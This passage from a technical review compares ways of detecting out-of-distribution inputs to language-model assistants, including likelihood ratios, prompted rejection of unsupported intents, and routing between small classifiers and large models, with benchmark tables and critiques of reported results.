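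The lemma guarantees the best result only when the ratio uses the true distributions. If two language models replace them, how well the ratio works depends on how well the models estimate those distributions.

### What the method requires

The fine-tuning has to teach the model to predict the ID texts themselves. Liu and colleagues' generative fine-tuning trains the model only to write a class name after the text, so a bank that already has such a classifier would need to train another version for the ratio. Zhang and colleagues used LoRA at rank 16 for most of their models and trained for 10 to 20 epochs, keeping the version that best predicted held-out ID texts.

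This kind of training needs ID texts but no class labels, which suits a company with thousands of old customer messages that nobody has sorted. At detection time, each message has to go through the model twice, once with the LoRA matrices switched on and once with them off. The system doesn't have to store any embeddings.

Developers can compute both likelihoods from the loss function that libraries provide for training. These functions often return the average loss per token, so developers have to multiply by the number of tokens to get the ratio defined above. Using the average instead can change how texts of different lengths rank.

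### Far-OOD inputs

Zhang and colleagues repeated the newsgroup tests of Uppaal and colleagues. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 2 7B alongside the earlier results, which used frozen RoBERTa-base and a distance-based score.

| OOD data | Likelihood, Llama 2 | Likelihood ratio, Llama 2 | Distance, frozen RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNLI | 0.020 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
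| RTE | 0.063 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| IMDB | 0.755 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Multi30K | 0.002 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| NewsCategory | 0.014 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The ratio scores 1.000 on all six tests. With Mistral, another 7-billion-parameter model, it scores at least 0.995. But a frozen model more than fifty times smaller had already scored almost perfectly on these tests, so they provide little evidence about whether the ratio is worth fine-tuning a model for.

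Length may also help the ratio here. If fine-tuning raises the log-probability of each ID token by 0.3, a post of 289 tokens gets a log ratio of about −87. A text of 19 tokens would reach only about −6, even with the same increase per token. This makes long ID texts easy to separate from short OOD ones. The ratio can also work without this advantage, as it does with the IMDB reviews, which are nearly as long as the posts.

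By the same arithmetic, a short ID message such as a five-token banking request would get a log ratio of only −1.5, which makes it hard to distinguish from an unsupported request.

### Near-OOD inputs and the value of labels

Three near-OOD tests, CLINC150, ROSTD and SNIPS, use short requests to digital assistants. In CLINC150, the OOD messages are the out-of-scope queries. In ROSTD, they are mostly subjective, vague or emotional remarks that fit none of the assistant's functions. SNIPS has seven intents, and Zhang and colleagues treated two of them, weather and restaurant bookings, as OOD.

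Zhang and colleagues compared the ratio with two detectors from other groups. In *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without In-Domain Labels*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2022) combined automatic clustering of the ID texts with contrastive training. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on class labels and used the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. The table gives AUROCs from Zhang and colleagues' own reruns.

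| Data | Likelihood, Llama 2 7B | Likelihood ratio, Llama 2 7B | Contrastive, no labels | Mahalanobis, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.963 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.902 | 0.982 |

The ratio beats the other methods that use no labels on all three datasets. On CLINC150 it loses badly to the detector that uses labels, with an FPR95 of 38.4% against 9.2%. (The paper doesn't state whether this is the share of OOD queries accepted or, as in some other papers, the share of ID queries rejected.)

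The choice of held-out intents may partly explain the win on SNIPS. Podolskiy and colleagues averaged over many random splits of SNIPS and found that results varied a lot between splits. Detection was hardest when one of two similar intents, searching for film screenings and searching for creative works, was ID and the other was OOD. In Zhang and colleagues' split, both are ID, and the two held-out intents have little in common with the rest.

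On CLINC150, even Llama 2's advantage over older models that don't use labels is uncertain. Podolskiy and colleagues also tested a likelihood ratio between two LSTMs, a much smaller and older kind of language model. One was trained on the ID texts and the other on the same texts with half the words replaced at random. This ratio reached an AUROC of 0.914, close to Llama 2's 0.917, but Zhang and colleagues got only 0.883 when they reran a method of this type. The two papers' test sets seem about equally hard, because the detector that uses labels scored 0.984 in one and 0.982 in the other. A well-tuned LSTM ratio may therefore match a 7-billion-parameter model on this dataset, although it did much worse on SNIPS.

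Labels help because training on them groups the embeddings by class. Podolskiy and colleagues found that after RoBERTa had learned CLINC150's 150 intents, the average embeddings of the classes were nearly at right angles to each other, and a typical query had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with its own class average. ID queries therefore vary mainly along about 150 directions. OOD queries also vary in the remaining directions, and the Mahalanobis distance gives extra weight to differences in those directions.

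After the model had been fine-tuned with labels, a version of the score that ignores classes and measures the distance to one overall average did about as well as the one that uses classes. So the benefit comes from training on the labels rather than using them during detection.

Training a model to predict in-distribution text doesn't require it to distinguish between intents. The model learns what requests to an assistant usually look like, and CLINC150's out-of-scope queries look much the same. Fine-tuning probably also makes an out-of-scope query such as "how are my sports teams doing" more probable, which lowers the query's ratio.

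Some of the remaining errors come from mislabeled examples in the dataset. For instance, CLINC150 labels a request for today's weather forecast as out-of-scope even though weather is a supported intent.

### Spam

Spam filtering can also be treated as OOD detection, with ordinary messages as ID data. On two of four spam datasets, likelihood alone did better than the ratio. The table gives AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For the last column, Zhang and colleagues replaced the base model with one fine-tuned on real spam.

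| Dataset | Likelihood, no spam seen | Ratio, no spam seen | Ratio, spam model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| LingSpam | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.998 |
| Enron | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

They attribute this to the base model being a poor proxy for some kinds of spam. SMS spam often contains deliberate misspellings to get past filters, and SpamAssassin emails are full of technical headers. Neither is typical natural language, so the base model also gives such text a low probability. Dividing that by the fine-tuned model's low probability cancels out the low value that made the text suspicious.

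The last column supports this explanation. With a better estimate of p_out, the ratio performs nearly perfectly on all four datasets. But it is then an ordinary supervised spam filter, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa does equally well with the same data.

For SMS, length could also explain why likelihood does well. Advertisements are often longer than personal text messages, and a longer text has a lower likelihood regardless of content. Saghir grouped messages from the same SMS collection by length and drew equal numbers of spam and ordinary messages from each group. One detector's AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.530, close to guessing, while another's fell only from 0.890 to 0.828. Saghir did not test likelihood or the likelihood ratio, but the first detector shows that a high AUROC on this dataset can come almost entirely from length. Likelihood's AUROC of 0.960 should be tested on length-matched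 messages before anyone relies on it.

### Scoring the answer instead of the question

Questions to a specialised assistant are often too short for the ratio to work well, so Zhang and colleagues had the fine-tuned model answer each question and included the answer in the score. A model trained for mathematics tends to give strange answers to other questions. For example, when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the mathematics model MetaMath calculated that 60% of the states have them and gave 30 as its final answer.

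They tried four versions of the ratio: for the question (q) alone, for the answer (a) alone, for both together, and for the answer given the question. The last uses the probability of the answer when the model is given the question as input. The log ratio for both together is the sum of the log ratios for the question and for the answer given the question.

The table gives AUROCs for three specialised models based on Llama 2. The ID data are competition mathematics problems, legal cases and questions about medical research. The OOD data are general reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD 2.0.

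| Model | Question | Answer | Both | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.739 |
| Law | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.205 | 0.392 |
| Medicine | 0.902 | 0.794 | 0.897 | 0.576 |

A different version has the highest AUROC in each row. In the full results, scoring the answer alone ranks first in only 3 of 18 tests, all with the law model, although Zhang and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms the others. It is the safest choice because its lowest AUROC is 0.496, while each of the other versions falls below 0.25 in at least one test. Scoring the answer given the question had an AUROC of 0.005 in one test with the law model.

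The question-only ratio may do badly on mathematics and law because developers of question-answering models often train them only on the answers. Fine-tuning then changes the probability of a question in ways nobody intended, and there is no reason to expect it to raise the probability of ID questions more than that of OOD questions. Whatever the cause, a developer can't tell in advance which version to use without some OOD questions to test them on. Generating an answer also takes much longer than scoring a question.

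### Does a larger model give a better ratio?

Reported results for the ratio are better with large models than with small ones. Jin and colleagues tried it with GPT-2, a 2019 decoder, and it did worse than their contrastive method. With Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters, the ratio outperforms the contrastive method on all three near-OOD datasets.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ratio improves with model size. But GPT-2 and Llama 2 also differ in training data and design, and their results come from two papers that may have split SNIPS differently. Zhang and colleagues don't report a GPT-2 ratio on their own test sets.

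Comparisons within one model family show no such improvement. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) tested the ratio again, as a baseline, on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The table lists their AUROCs alongside those for Llama 2. Each AG News figure is the average of four tests, one for each topic in the dataset, with that topic as ID and the other three as OOD.

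| Data | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 2, 9B | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.973 | 0.955 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| SNIPS | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| CLINC150 | 0.866 | 0.849 | 0.917 | 0.915 |
| AG News | 0.765 | 0.753 | – | – |

The larger Gemma 2 model does better than the smaller one on one dataset and worse on three. Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters does better than the larger Gemma 2 on every dataset they share, so the model family or the details of fine-tuning seem to matter more than size. In spam detection with no spam examples to learn from, going from 7 to 13 billion parameters lowered Llama 2's AUROC on three of the four datasets, including a drop from 0.866 to 0.810 on SMS.

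A larger model gives a better estimate of human language in general, which should improve the numerator of the ratio. But it may also already predict the ID texts well before it is fine-tuned, leaving less room for fine-tuning to improve those predictions. These two effects could cancel out, although neither paper tests this.

The ratio's weakness is clearest on AG News. Both Gemma models scored at least 0.994 on far-OOD tests with newsgroup posts, but they did much worse at telling business news from news on other topics. Fine-tuning on business articles probably makes the model assign a higher likelihood to all news writing.

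Shaheen and Mendelson's own detector did better than the ratio on AG News without fine-tuning the language model. With the smaller Gemma model, it averaged 0.92, compared with 0.765 for the ratio. The detector uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that translate a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable topic, such as company acquisitions. The detector counts how often one feature follows another from one layer to the next in ID texts, then flags texts with unusual sequences.

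Many of its mistakes there were understandable, such as accepting a science and technology story about Intel's profits as business news. On CLINC150, however, the ratio did better, scoring 0.866 to the new detector's 0.739. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse to distinguish 150 narrow intents. With larger models, their detector improved on CLINC150, reaching 0.836 with the 9-billion-parameter model, but fell to about 0.85 on AG News.

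## Can a model simply be asked whether an input belongs?

A developer can list the supported requests in a prompt and ask a language model whether a message fits any of them, rather than measuring distances or probabilities. This worked badly at first, and in a 2024 test ChatGPT caught fewer than a quarter of unsupported banking questions. Newer models catch most of them, but small fine-tuned detectors are often just as accurate and answer hundreds of times faster.

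### What goes into the prompt

A prompt for a bank's assistant could read:

> A bank's assistant can make a transfer, cancel a transfer, or report a lost card. Which of these does the message below ask for? Reply with its name, or with "unknown" if none fits.
>
> Message: What is in my bank accounts?

In prompted detection, the prompt lists the classes and tells the model to name one. If the input belongs to none of them, the correct reply is "unknown". Listing the classes avoids the problem that made output-based scores so erratic in frozen LLaMA models. The method needs no stored messages and no access to the model's embeddings or logits, so it also works with models that companies offer only as an online service.

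The prompt above treats "unknown" as one more possible answer. A developer can also ask the model directly whether a message is an outlier, then use a second prompt to classify the rest. Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt (2026), in *Prompting for the Unknown*, compared the two approaches on three intent datasets. They used four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, treated a fifth of the intents as unknown, and put the five most similar labelled messages in each prompt. Asking directly caught more of the unknown messages but also produced more false alarms. This may be because a question about outliers steers the model towards differences.

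A third kind of prompt asks for a number, such as an anomaly score between 0 and 1, to which the developer can apply a threshold. The other two kinds leave no threshold to adjust, so researchers can't fix the share of supported messages at 95% and compare the rest. They usually report recall, the share of OOD messages that the model catches. Recall ignores false alarms, and a model that always replied "unknown" would score 100%. Many papers therefore add the F1 score,

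F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where R is recall and P is precision, the share of rejected messages that really are OOD.

### Early results with ChatGPT

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Known*, gave ChatGPT (then based on GPT-3.5) the names of half the intents in Banking77 and tested it on messages from the whole dataset. It detected 22.2% of the messages with unlisted intents, while two small fine-tuned detectors, UniNL and KNN-CL, detected 78.2% and 85.3%. The comparison favours the detectors, which had learned from roughly a hundred labelled messages per intent, whereas ChatGPT had only the names. But a developer with an established assistant would face the same choice.

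ChatGPT did worse as the list of supported intents grew. Wang and colleagues kept the number of unknown intents at 20 and varied the number of known ones. The table gives recall on the unknown intents.

| Known intents | ChatGPT, names only | ChatGPT, 1 example each | ChatGPT, 5 examples each | UniNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.6% | 88.5% | 88.9% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 51.7% | 76.8% | 79.5% | 89.1% |
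| 20 | 48.5% | 62.4% | 65.8% | 87.9% |
| 30 | 30.6% | 54.4% | 47.6% | 78.1% |
| 40 | 31.9% | 45.6% | 32.8% | 77.3% |

Each added name gives an unsupported message another chance to seem to fit. If each name had an independent 6% chance of being wrongly matched to such a message, recall would be about 73% with five names and 8% with forty. Recall actually fell much more slowly, probably because most names are too unlike any given message to be mistaken for a match. A few similar names cause most of the errors. For example, ChatGPT assigned "Can you tell me if my topup has been cancelled?" to an intent about the fee for topping up by bank transfer.

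With 40 known intents, adding five examples of each to the prompt raised accuracy on supported messages from 67.3% to 86.8% but barely changed recall on unsupported ones. One example of each was better for detecting unsupported messages. Wang and colleagues suggest that too many examples act as noise. Alternatively, each example may give the model one more thing that an unsupported message can resemble.

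Long lists also led to invalid replies. When the prompt named all 150 CLINC150 intents, about 8.5% of ChatGPT's replies were neither a listed intent nor "unknown". Asked how many prime numbers there are between 0 and 100, it replied "math", which was not on the list. That label describes the question sensibly, and a program with looser rules for reading replies could have counted it as a rejection.

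The wording of the prompt also affected recall, which ranged from 28.4% to 49.5% across the five versions Wang and colleagues tried on Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Asking the model to give its reasons before its answer lowered recall from 49.5% to 42.0%.

### Broad classes are harder to police

Both what a list's classes cover and how many there are can make it difficult. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) tested the effect of coverage separately from the number of classes. (They are not the group that distinguished background from semantic shift.) They wrote messages for 20 narrow shopping intents, such as asking for laptops under a certain price or checking whether a particular laptop has enough memory. They then merged up to five related intents into one broader intent, and gave the models one to five of the resulting intents at a time.

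Detection got worse as the intents became broader and as their number grew. All the large models declined more than a small fine-tuned encoder did. Breadth barely affected how accurately the large models sorted supported messages, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would miss the decline in detection.

Suppose a shop's assistant has one intent that covers recommendations by price and by delivery date. A customer asks for a laptop with good reviews. The assistant doesn't support this, but a model that has inferred that the intent covers recommendations in general will accept the request. Separate intents for price and delivery date would make the boundary clearer.

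The comparison with the encoder has a complication. Arora and colleagues computed AUROC for the large models by giving each message a score of 1 if the model named an intent and 0 if it rejected the message. With only two possible scores, many pairs tie, and each tie counts as half. If the model accepts a share a of supported messages and catches a share r of unsupported ones, then

AUROC = ar + ½[a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r] = (a + r) / 2

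A model that accepts 95% of supported messages and catches 60% of the others gets an AUROC of 0.775. The encoder's AUROC uses a graded confidence score, which usually gives a higher figure for a detector of similar quality. This could explain a steady gap between the encoder and the large models, but it doesn't obviously explain why the gap widened.

### Naming the anomaly changes the task

A prompt can also describe what the model should reject. *AD-LLM* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this helps by asking three models for anomaly scores on five datasets. In each dataset, one category served as the anomaly and the rest were normal. One prompt named only the normal categories, and the other also named the anomaly. The table shows AUROC with the first prompt and then the second. The last column shows the AUROC of the best of 18 conventional detectors trained on normal texts.

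| Dataset (anomaly) | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Best conventional detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (world news) | 0.823 → 0.875 | 0.933 → 0.929 | 0.910 → 0.927 | 0.923 |
| BBC News (entertainment) | 0.791 → 0.861 | 0.957 → 0.992 | 0.821 → 0.958 | 0.973 |
| IMDB (negative reviews) | 0.737 → 0.863 | 0.935 → 0.967 | 0.854 → 0.963 | 0.737 |
| N24News (food) | 0.627 → 0.878 | 0.767 → 0.990 | 0.821 → 0.951 | 0.832 |
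| SMS Spam (spam) | 0.756 → 0.949 | 0.794 → 0.986 | 0.880 → 0.954 | 0.940 |

The paper's text describes GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 as consistently better than the conventional detectors, but when the prompt names only the normal categories, GPT-4o leads on two datasets and DeepSeek-V3 on one. This standard is demanding, though, because it uses the best of the 18 detectors for each dataset, and nobody could have known beforehand which one that would be.

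Once the prompt names the anomaly, the model only has to decide which of several described categories a text belongs to, which is ordinary classification rather than recognising something unfamiliar. A bank can write such a prompt for unsupported requests that its developers have thought of. The results don't show whether a model told to look out for food articles would also notice articles on a subject the prompt doesn't mention.

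The benefit of naming the anomaly in the prompt depends on how clearly the normal categories already imply it. With film reviews, the only normal category is "positive", so a model can easily infer that negative reviews don't belong, and naming them adds little to GPT-4o's AUROC. N24News has 23 normal categories, including "Health", "Well", "Travel" and "Style". A restaurant review or a recipe could plausibly fit one of these, and GPT-4o's AUROC rises from 0.767 to 0.990 when the prompt names food as the anomaly.

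Prompting also has an advantage over embeddings on the film reviews. In Xiao and Fan's similar test, no embeddings did much better than guessing. The word "positive" in the prompt specifies which difference matters, while a distance-based detector has to infer it from the stored reviews, which are alike in many other ways.

Describing the normal categories in more detail can improve the prompt without naming the anomaly. Descriptions that GPT-4o wrote itself raised its AUROC on N24News from 0.767 to 0.879, but DeepSeek-V3 did worse on AG News with descriptions than without them.

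Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the three, also followed instructions less reliably. It gave every text a score of zero unless it wrote an explanation first. Sometimes it repeated the same sentence until it ran out of space. This and similar errors affected 898 of the 19,227 N24News texts when the prompt named the anomaly. Yang, Nian and colleagues excluded the failed texts from the results, but a deployed system would still have to accept or reject them.

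### How much have newer models improved?

Sali and Toraman (2025), in *Navigating the Unknown*, gave GPT-4o the kind of test that ChatGPT had failed, again holding out half the intents in each dataset. To prevent invented labels, they presented each remaining intent as a "tool" (a function the model can call), added a "fallback" tool for everything else, and forced the model to choose one. The table compares their results with the earlier ones. Recall and F1 are for messages from the held-out intents.

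| Detector | Banking77 recall | Banking77 F1 | CLINC150 recall | CLINC150 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), names only | 22.2% | 33.8% | 37.3% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o, names only | 66.0% | 71.6% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| UniNL, fine-tuned | 78.2% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 85.8% |
| KNN-CL, fine-tuned | 85.3% | 82.0% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

The two papers used different random splits and prompts, so small differences between their results mean little, but the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o is far too large to explain that way. GPT-4o still does worse than both fine-tuned detectors on Banking77, where all the intents come from one domain, but it does about as well as UniNL on CLINC150. Comparing GPT-4o only with Sali and Toraman's own baseline makes it look stronger than it is, because that baseline, a small classifier with a frozen encoder and a confidence threshold, caught only 42.5% of the unknown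 messages on Banking77.

GPT-4o also handles long lists of intents better, though its recall on CLINC150 still fell from 87.4% with 37 known intents to 78.7% with 112. On a smaller dataset from real insurance customers, recall with up to ten examples per intent fell from 87.9% with 17 intents to 63.7% with 51. Many of the insurance intents had only about five training messages.

Shortening the list of intents can make detection worse. When Sali and Toraman gave GPT-4o only the five intents whose names were most similar to the message, recall fell from 66.0% to 58.9% on Banking77 and from 82.9% to 74.5% on CLINC150. The filter removes names that an unsupported message was unlikely to match anyway and keeps the ones most likely to be chosen by mistake. The model may also recognize a poor match more easily when given the full list of intents.

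### Claude Haiku against RoBERTa

The most favourable recent result for prompting comes from Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast Anthropic model, the names of all 150 CLINC150 intents and let it answer "oos" for out-of-scope. It caught 85.6% of the dataset's out-of-scope queries, compared with 58.1% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base.

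This recall is almost four times ChatGPT's 22.2% from two years earlier, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the inputs were different. Wang and colleagues used banking messages whose intents they had removed from the list, so many of the unknown messages closely resembled known ones. Rodrigues and Vas used CLINC150's ready-made out-of-scope queries, which are often further from any supported request. Held-out CLINC150 intents, on which ChatGPT scored 37.3% and GPT-4o scored 82.9%, are a better guide to progress over time.

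The fine-tuned models being compared also differed. UniNL and KNN-CL learned only from supported messages and used scores based on their embeddings. Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa to treat "out-of-scope" as a 151st class, using the 250 examples that come with the training set. Those examples can cover only a small part of what a user might say, and the model learned to reject very little.

The published figures reveal how little. Rearranging the F1 formula gives the precision,

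P = F1 · R / (2R − F1)

The test contains 1,000 out-of-scope queries and 4,500 supported ones. RoBERTa caught 581 of the out-of-scope queries with an F1 of 73.0%, so its precision was about 98% and it wrongly rejected about 10 supported queries (0.2%). Claude caught 856 with an F1 of 85.0%, so its precision was about 84% and it wrongly rejected about 160 (3.5%). A developer willing to accept more false alarms could have made RoBERTa reject more queries.

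Chen and colleagues' results with a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base suggest how much this would have helped. With the Mahalanobis score, the model caught about 88% of the out-of-scope queries while wrongly rejecting 5% of supported ones. That is close to Claude's result, though RoBERTa-base is far smaller and had seen no out-of-scope examples. So the test shows that a prompted model can match a good fine-tuned detector on this dataset without any training messages, but not that fine-tuned encoders are bad at the task.

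Claude was less accurate than RoBERTa on supported queries (89.2% compared with 96.0%). As with LLaMA, some of the queries may also have been in its training data, a concern Grote and colleagues raise about their own tests.

Prompting has a clearer advantage when the list of intents changes. Rodrigues and Vas split CLINC150 into two imaginary apps with 75 intents each. RoBERTa trained on the first app got 96.8% of that app's queries right but could not get any of the second app's right, because its output layer had no labels for them. Claude got about 94% right on both after reading the appropriate list. The situation is realistic for a company that builds a new assistant for every customer.

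*Skill-Use* (2026) tests more recent frontier models on a related problem. It includes 53 tasks where an AI agent should not use the skill it has available. (A skill is a package of instructions for a particular kind of job.) Six models behaved alike on 44 of these tasks. On the other nine, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 accounted for most of the inappropriate uses. All the models avoided the skill when the mismatch was obvious, such as the name of the wrong software framework. Deciding whether to use a skill differs from sorting a customer's message, but very capable models evidently still accept some poor matches.

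### Do larger models do better when asked?

With frozen embeddings, LLaMA's near-OOD detection was best at the largest size. Larger prompted models also tend to do better within some families, but there are large exceptions. Arora and colleagues tested seven models on six collections of messages from real services that sold products such as mattresses and fitness supplements or answered shopping questions.

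Each few-shot prompt described the intents, included the training messages most similar to the new one, and asked the model to reason before answering. Arora and colleagues also replaced many intent names with meaningless labels, especially in the public datasets, so the model had to rely on the descriptions and examples. The baseline, SetFit, is a small sentence encoder fine-tuned for each dataset. The table gives averages over the six datasets.

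| Model | Out-of-scope recall | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33.3% | 0.597 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40.7% | 0.634 |
| Mistral Large | 64.1% | 0.735 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 24.6% | 0.599 |
| Claude 2 | 57.9% | 0.737 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60.1% | 0.736 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 45.8% | 0.711 |
| SetFit | 37.8% | 0.600 |
| SetFit with altered messages | 48.9% | 0.658 |

Recall nearly doubles from Mistral 7B to Mistral Large. But Claude 3 Sonnet, the larger and more expensive model, catches fewer out-of-scope messages than Claude 3 Haiku, and its recall isn't higher on any of the six datasets. Sonnet still has the higher overall F1 on the three shopping datasets. It seems to be better at finding the right intent but less likely to answer that none applies.

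GPT-4 showed the same pattern in Wang and colleagues' tests. With 20 known intents, it correctly classified 87.5% of the messages that matched one, compared with 74.8% for ChatGPT, but its recall on unknown intents was only one percentage point higher (49.5% against 48.5%).

The dataset often mattered more than the model. Claude 3 Haiku caught 96.1% of out-of-scope messages on a shopping dataset with eight intents, but only 2 out of 56 on another dataset. In that second dataset, the messages came from a question-and-answer forum and the training examples came from a shopping assistant. Mistral Large did best on it but still missed nearly three-quarters of the out-of-scope messages.

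Other comparisons also leave the effect of size unclear. In Grote and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was the weakest of the four models, but the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 was among the best, alongside a 70-billion-parameter Llama. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar, 2025) compared two 70-billion-parameter models on dialogue from television shows. Llama 3 had an out-of-scope F1 of 11.6%, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 had 35.1%. The models are the same size, so the difference must come from how their developers trained them.

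SetFit's last row shows the result of a simple technique for small models. Arora and colleagues took ordinary training messages, deleted the keywords or replaced them with random letters, and labelled the results out-of-scope. For example, "Looking for a gaming laptop" might become "looking for a XYCVD QSDER". Training on these messages teaches the encoder not to identify a request by its opening words alone. It raised recall from 37.8% to 48.9%, higher than four of the seven large models.

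### The cost of asking

Rodrigues and Vas timed 1,000 requests. Claude Haiku took a median of 981 milliseconds, and one request in twenty took more than 1,787. RoBERTa, running on their own machine, was about 400 times as fast, at 2.4 milliseconds. They treat 500 milliseconds as the limit for natural spoken conversation, and Claude Haiku's median is almost twice that.

The price was low by comparison, at $0.25 per 1,000 requests, or $2.50 a day for a bank that receives 10,000 messages daily. Prompts with many examples cost more because providers charge by the token. For a prompt that simply lists names, the delay is likely to matter more than the price.

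### Asking only when the small model is unsure

A common compromise is routing, where a small classifier handles the messages it can classify with high confidence and passes the rest to a large model. Arora and colleagues measure the confidence of their small classifier, SetFit, by running it up to 20 times on the same message, each time with a random 10% of its internal connections switched off. If the runs give different intents, the message goes to the large model.

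With ten runs per message and Claude 3 Haiku as the large model, the average response time was 1.0 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for Haiku alone. The overall F1 was 0.696, between SetFit's 0.658 and Haiku's 0.736. The average response time can be misleading because customers with unusual questions still wait for the large model.

Routing can also weaken detection. If the small classifier never rejects anything itself, an unsupported message must pass two tests before the system catches it. The small model has to be unsure, and then the large model has to say "unknown". The overall recall is

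R = (share of OOD messages routed) × (share of those that the large model rejects)

If the classifier sends 80% of unsupported messages to the large model and the large model rejects 70% of those, the system catches 56% of unsupported messages. A more accurate large model can't catch the 20% that the classifier doesn't send to it.

Castillo-López and colleagues found an extreme case in conversations with a hospital's receptionist robot. When a fine-tuned BERT classifier rejected every message for which its prediction was uncertain, its out-of-scope F1 was 40.7%. When it passed those messages to the larger Llama 3 instead, the F1 fell to zero, because Llama accepted the out-of-scope messages that BERT had correctly flagged.

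They improved this by giving the large model a shorter list of intents, adding BERT's most probable ones in order until their combined probability reached 85%. Out-of-scope F1 rose from 13.3% to 40.5% with Mixtral and from 33.3% to 45.0% with DeepSeek-R1. On the television dialogue, the shorter list made little difference for DeepSeek-R1 and slightly hurt Llama 3. Sali and Toraman's filter reduced GPT-4o's recall, so developers should test such a filter on their own messages before relying on it.

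Zaera and colleagues found that the best share of messages to route to the large model depends on whether that model has been fine-tuned on the task. Before they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, overall F1 on their company's data fell from 0.831 when they routed few messages to it to 0.748 when they routed all of them. After fine-tuning, F1 stayed between 0.850 and 0.857, and was again lowest when they routed every message.

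### Checking one guess at a time

Sali and Toraman instead use a small classifier to predict the message's intent. They then give the large model up to 45 examples of that intent only and use it to check whether the message belongs with them. The large model doesn't need the full list of intents, so the number of intents matters much less.

On CLINC150, this raised recall to 96.8% for GPT-4o, from 54.8% to 96.5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and from 55.5% to 95.1% for Llama 3.1 70B. The weaker models had evidently found it harder to choose from a long list than to judge a single match. Banking77 remained harder, and GPT-4o's recall there was 62.7%. A more sceptical prompt raised this to 84.0%, while the F1 on supported intents fell only from 93.0% to 89.7%. Changing the wording therefore works like moving a threshold, but less precisely. The method saves tokens, but it still calls the large model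 for every message, so the delay remains.

Arora and colleagues use embedding similarity, rather than the model's own answer, to decide whether a message is out of scope. They first ask Mistral 7B to choose an intent, without offering "unknown" as an option. They then take the embedding of the prompt's last token and compute its average cosine similarity to the training messages of the chosen intent. If the similarity is too low, the system rejects the message. On three public datasets, out-of-scope recall rose from 46.5% to 71.5%, from 37.6% to 78.2%, and from 20.5% to 95.0%.

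Some of that gain comes from rejecting more messages of every kind. On the third dataset, accuracy on supported messages fell from 68.9% to 41.1%, which few companies would accept. The results on the second dataset are more encouraging, because recall rose by about 41 percentage points while accuracy fell by about 13. The extra step took around 300 milliseconds and requires a model whose embeddings the developer can read.

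Large and small models also make different mistakes, which is another reason to combine them. Grote and colleagues took a majority vote among their four large models and another among three small classifiers. On messages with unknown intents, the large models' vote was right 42.0% of the time and the small models' vote 38.0%, but at least one was right 60.6% of the time. A system that rejected a message whenever either group did would catch more unsupported requests but also raise more false alarms. Grote and colleagues suggest instead that a person review the messages on which the two groups disagree.

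## Do the results hold outside sentence classification?

The results hold only partly outside sentence classification. In summarisation, scores based on embeddings again detect unfamiliar inputs better than scores based on the model's output. But the simple distances that worked well on newsgroup posts often fail to separate articles from two news publishers, and they do poorly in translation. There is less evidence about model size because several of these studies test only one size per task.

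### Which distribution counts as "in"?

Developers of a bank's assistant can collect examples of each intent on its list, but a general assistant has no such list. Users may ask it for a recipe or for help with a tax form, and its pre-training text probably covers both.

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, define an input x as OOD if p_in(x) < ε, where p_in is the ID distribution and ε is a small threshold. This definition requires a choice of p_in, which they point out is ambiguous for large language models because developers train them in several phases and often keep the data secret. The distribution could describe the pre-training text, the conversations from a later phase, or the requests that a company wants its assistant to handle. The company has to decide which requests those are, even if everything about the model's training is known.

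An input can also be far from a task's data but close to pre-training data, or the reverse. The question about the first American in space is OOD for a transfer assistant but resembles pre-training text. The message "pls trnsfr 50 to svngs" is a supported request, and other customers may write theirs in much the same way, but that spelling is probably rare in pre-training text. A detector that measured distance from pre-training data might accept the trivia question and reject the transfer request, which is the opposite of what the bank wants.

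### Perplexity as a stand-in for pre-training data

Few researchers can search a large model's pre-training data, so they often use perplexity to estimate how unfamiliar a text is. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) )

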